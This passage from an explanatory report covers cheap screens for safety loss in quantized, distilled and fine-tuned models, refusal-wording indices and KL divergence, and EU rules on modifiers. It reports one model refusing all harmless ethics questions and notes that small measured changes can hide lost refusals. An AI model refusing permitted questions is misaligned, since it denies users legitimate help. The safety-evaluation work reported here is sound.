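### Two cheaper screens

Full testing takes time, and a developer may have dozens of builds to check. Kadadekar proposed the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which measures how much a model's refusals change in wording. It combines four features: how many refusals share the most common opening, how many different openings there are, how evenly the refusals spread across them, and how long the refusals are. The index scales the change in each feature to between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted sum:

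RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is a scaled change, and each weight w depends on how strongly its feature correlated with lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten builds that lost many refusals but kept all or most of their text quality. It rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low risk.

Kadadekar chose the weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed, and other builds of the same model remained in the data. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the index before using it with other models or software.

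A tester also needs both models' replies to harmful requests to compute the index, so the index saves only the work of judging them. It could fail on a fine-tuned model that has a new writing style but still refuses everything it did before, or on one that refuses in the same words as before but on fewer subjects.

The other screen uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the derived model's predictions have moved from the original's. Kini and colleagues estimated it over whole replies sampled from the derived model. The table shows their estimates for three 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models compared with the same Qwen chat model, along with results for two of the behaviors from the audit.

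| Model | KL, ethics questions | Harmless ethics questions refused (%) | KL, toxicity prompts | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 19 | 46.4 | 346 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 27 | 49.8 | 357 | 23.3 |
| s1.1 | 410 | 100 | 474 | 40 |

The model that diverged most from its original also behaved worst, which supports using the divergence as a warning sign. But no single cutoff would work. On ethics questions, a model with a divergence of 19 refused almost half of the harmless questions. On toxicity prompts, ordinary chat training produced a divergence of 23 between the pretrained Qwen model and its chat version. The measure adds up over a whole reply, so long reasoning traces increase it even if each token changes little. It also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a model that has become safer can score as high as one that has become less safe.

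A small divergence doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since Kaya's half-size rounding error changed Llama's compliance while hardly affecting its predictions. Checking the refusal direction worked no better in Kadadekar's study, because the direction stayed almost unchanged (cosine above 0.97) even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. These screens can help a developer decide which builds to test first, but a small measured change doesn't justify skipping the direct tests.

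### Who has to retest

Labs publish little about whether small or compressed versions go through the same safety tests as the main model. Kini and colleagues checked whether reports on reasoning models and related releases included tests in six areas: safety, toxicity, stereotyping, privacy, ethics, and performance on unfamiliar questions. By their count, the reports on Qwen3, DeepScaleR and the s1 models covered none of these, the report on DeepSeek's distilled models covered only safety, and reports from OpenAI and Anthropic covered safety and stereotyping. They counted only published tests, so a lab may have done more in private, and a published test may not compare the model with its original. OpenAI said in 2025 that it publishes its safety testing for big launches, and concluded from the GPT-4o case that no launch is small.

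European Union law places few duties on people outside the labs who modify models. The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

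For further training of the same model, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original learned from 15 trillion tokens, whoever modifies it would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. One pass over 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each is a millionth of that. Quantization and simple merging involve no training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning and minor modifications fall below the threshold.

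The threshold is easy to apply and spares hobbyists and small companies a lot of paperwork. But it is a poor guide to safety, because the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 showed that one training pass over a small, harmless dataset can greatly increase harmful replies. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says its approach may change.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold may not have to test refusals. For most models, the modifier has to document the modification, summarize its training data and have a copyright policy for that data. The modifier has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, only if the original has systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. A company that builds a modified model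 into a product may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

The original developer remains responsible for the smaller versions it releases itself. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer normally must bring in independent evaluators for a model with systemic risk. According to an online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer can avoid this requirement by showing that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark results. Because this is a claim of equivalence, a regulator could reasonably ask for the margin, the number of prompts and how many results changed in each direction.
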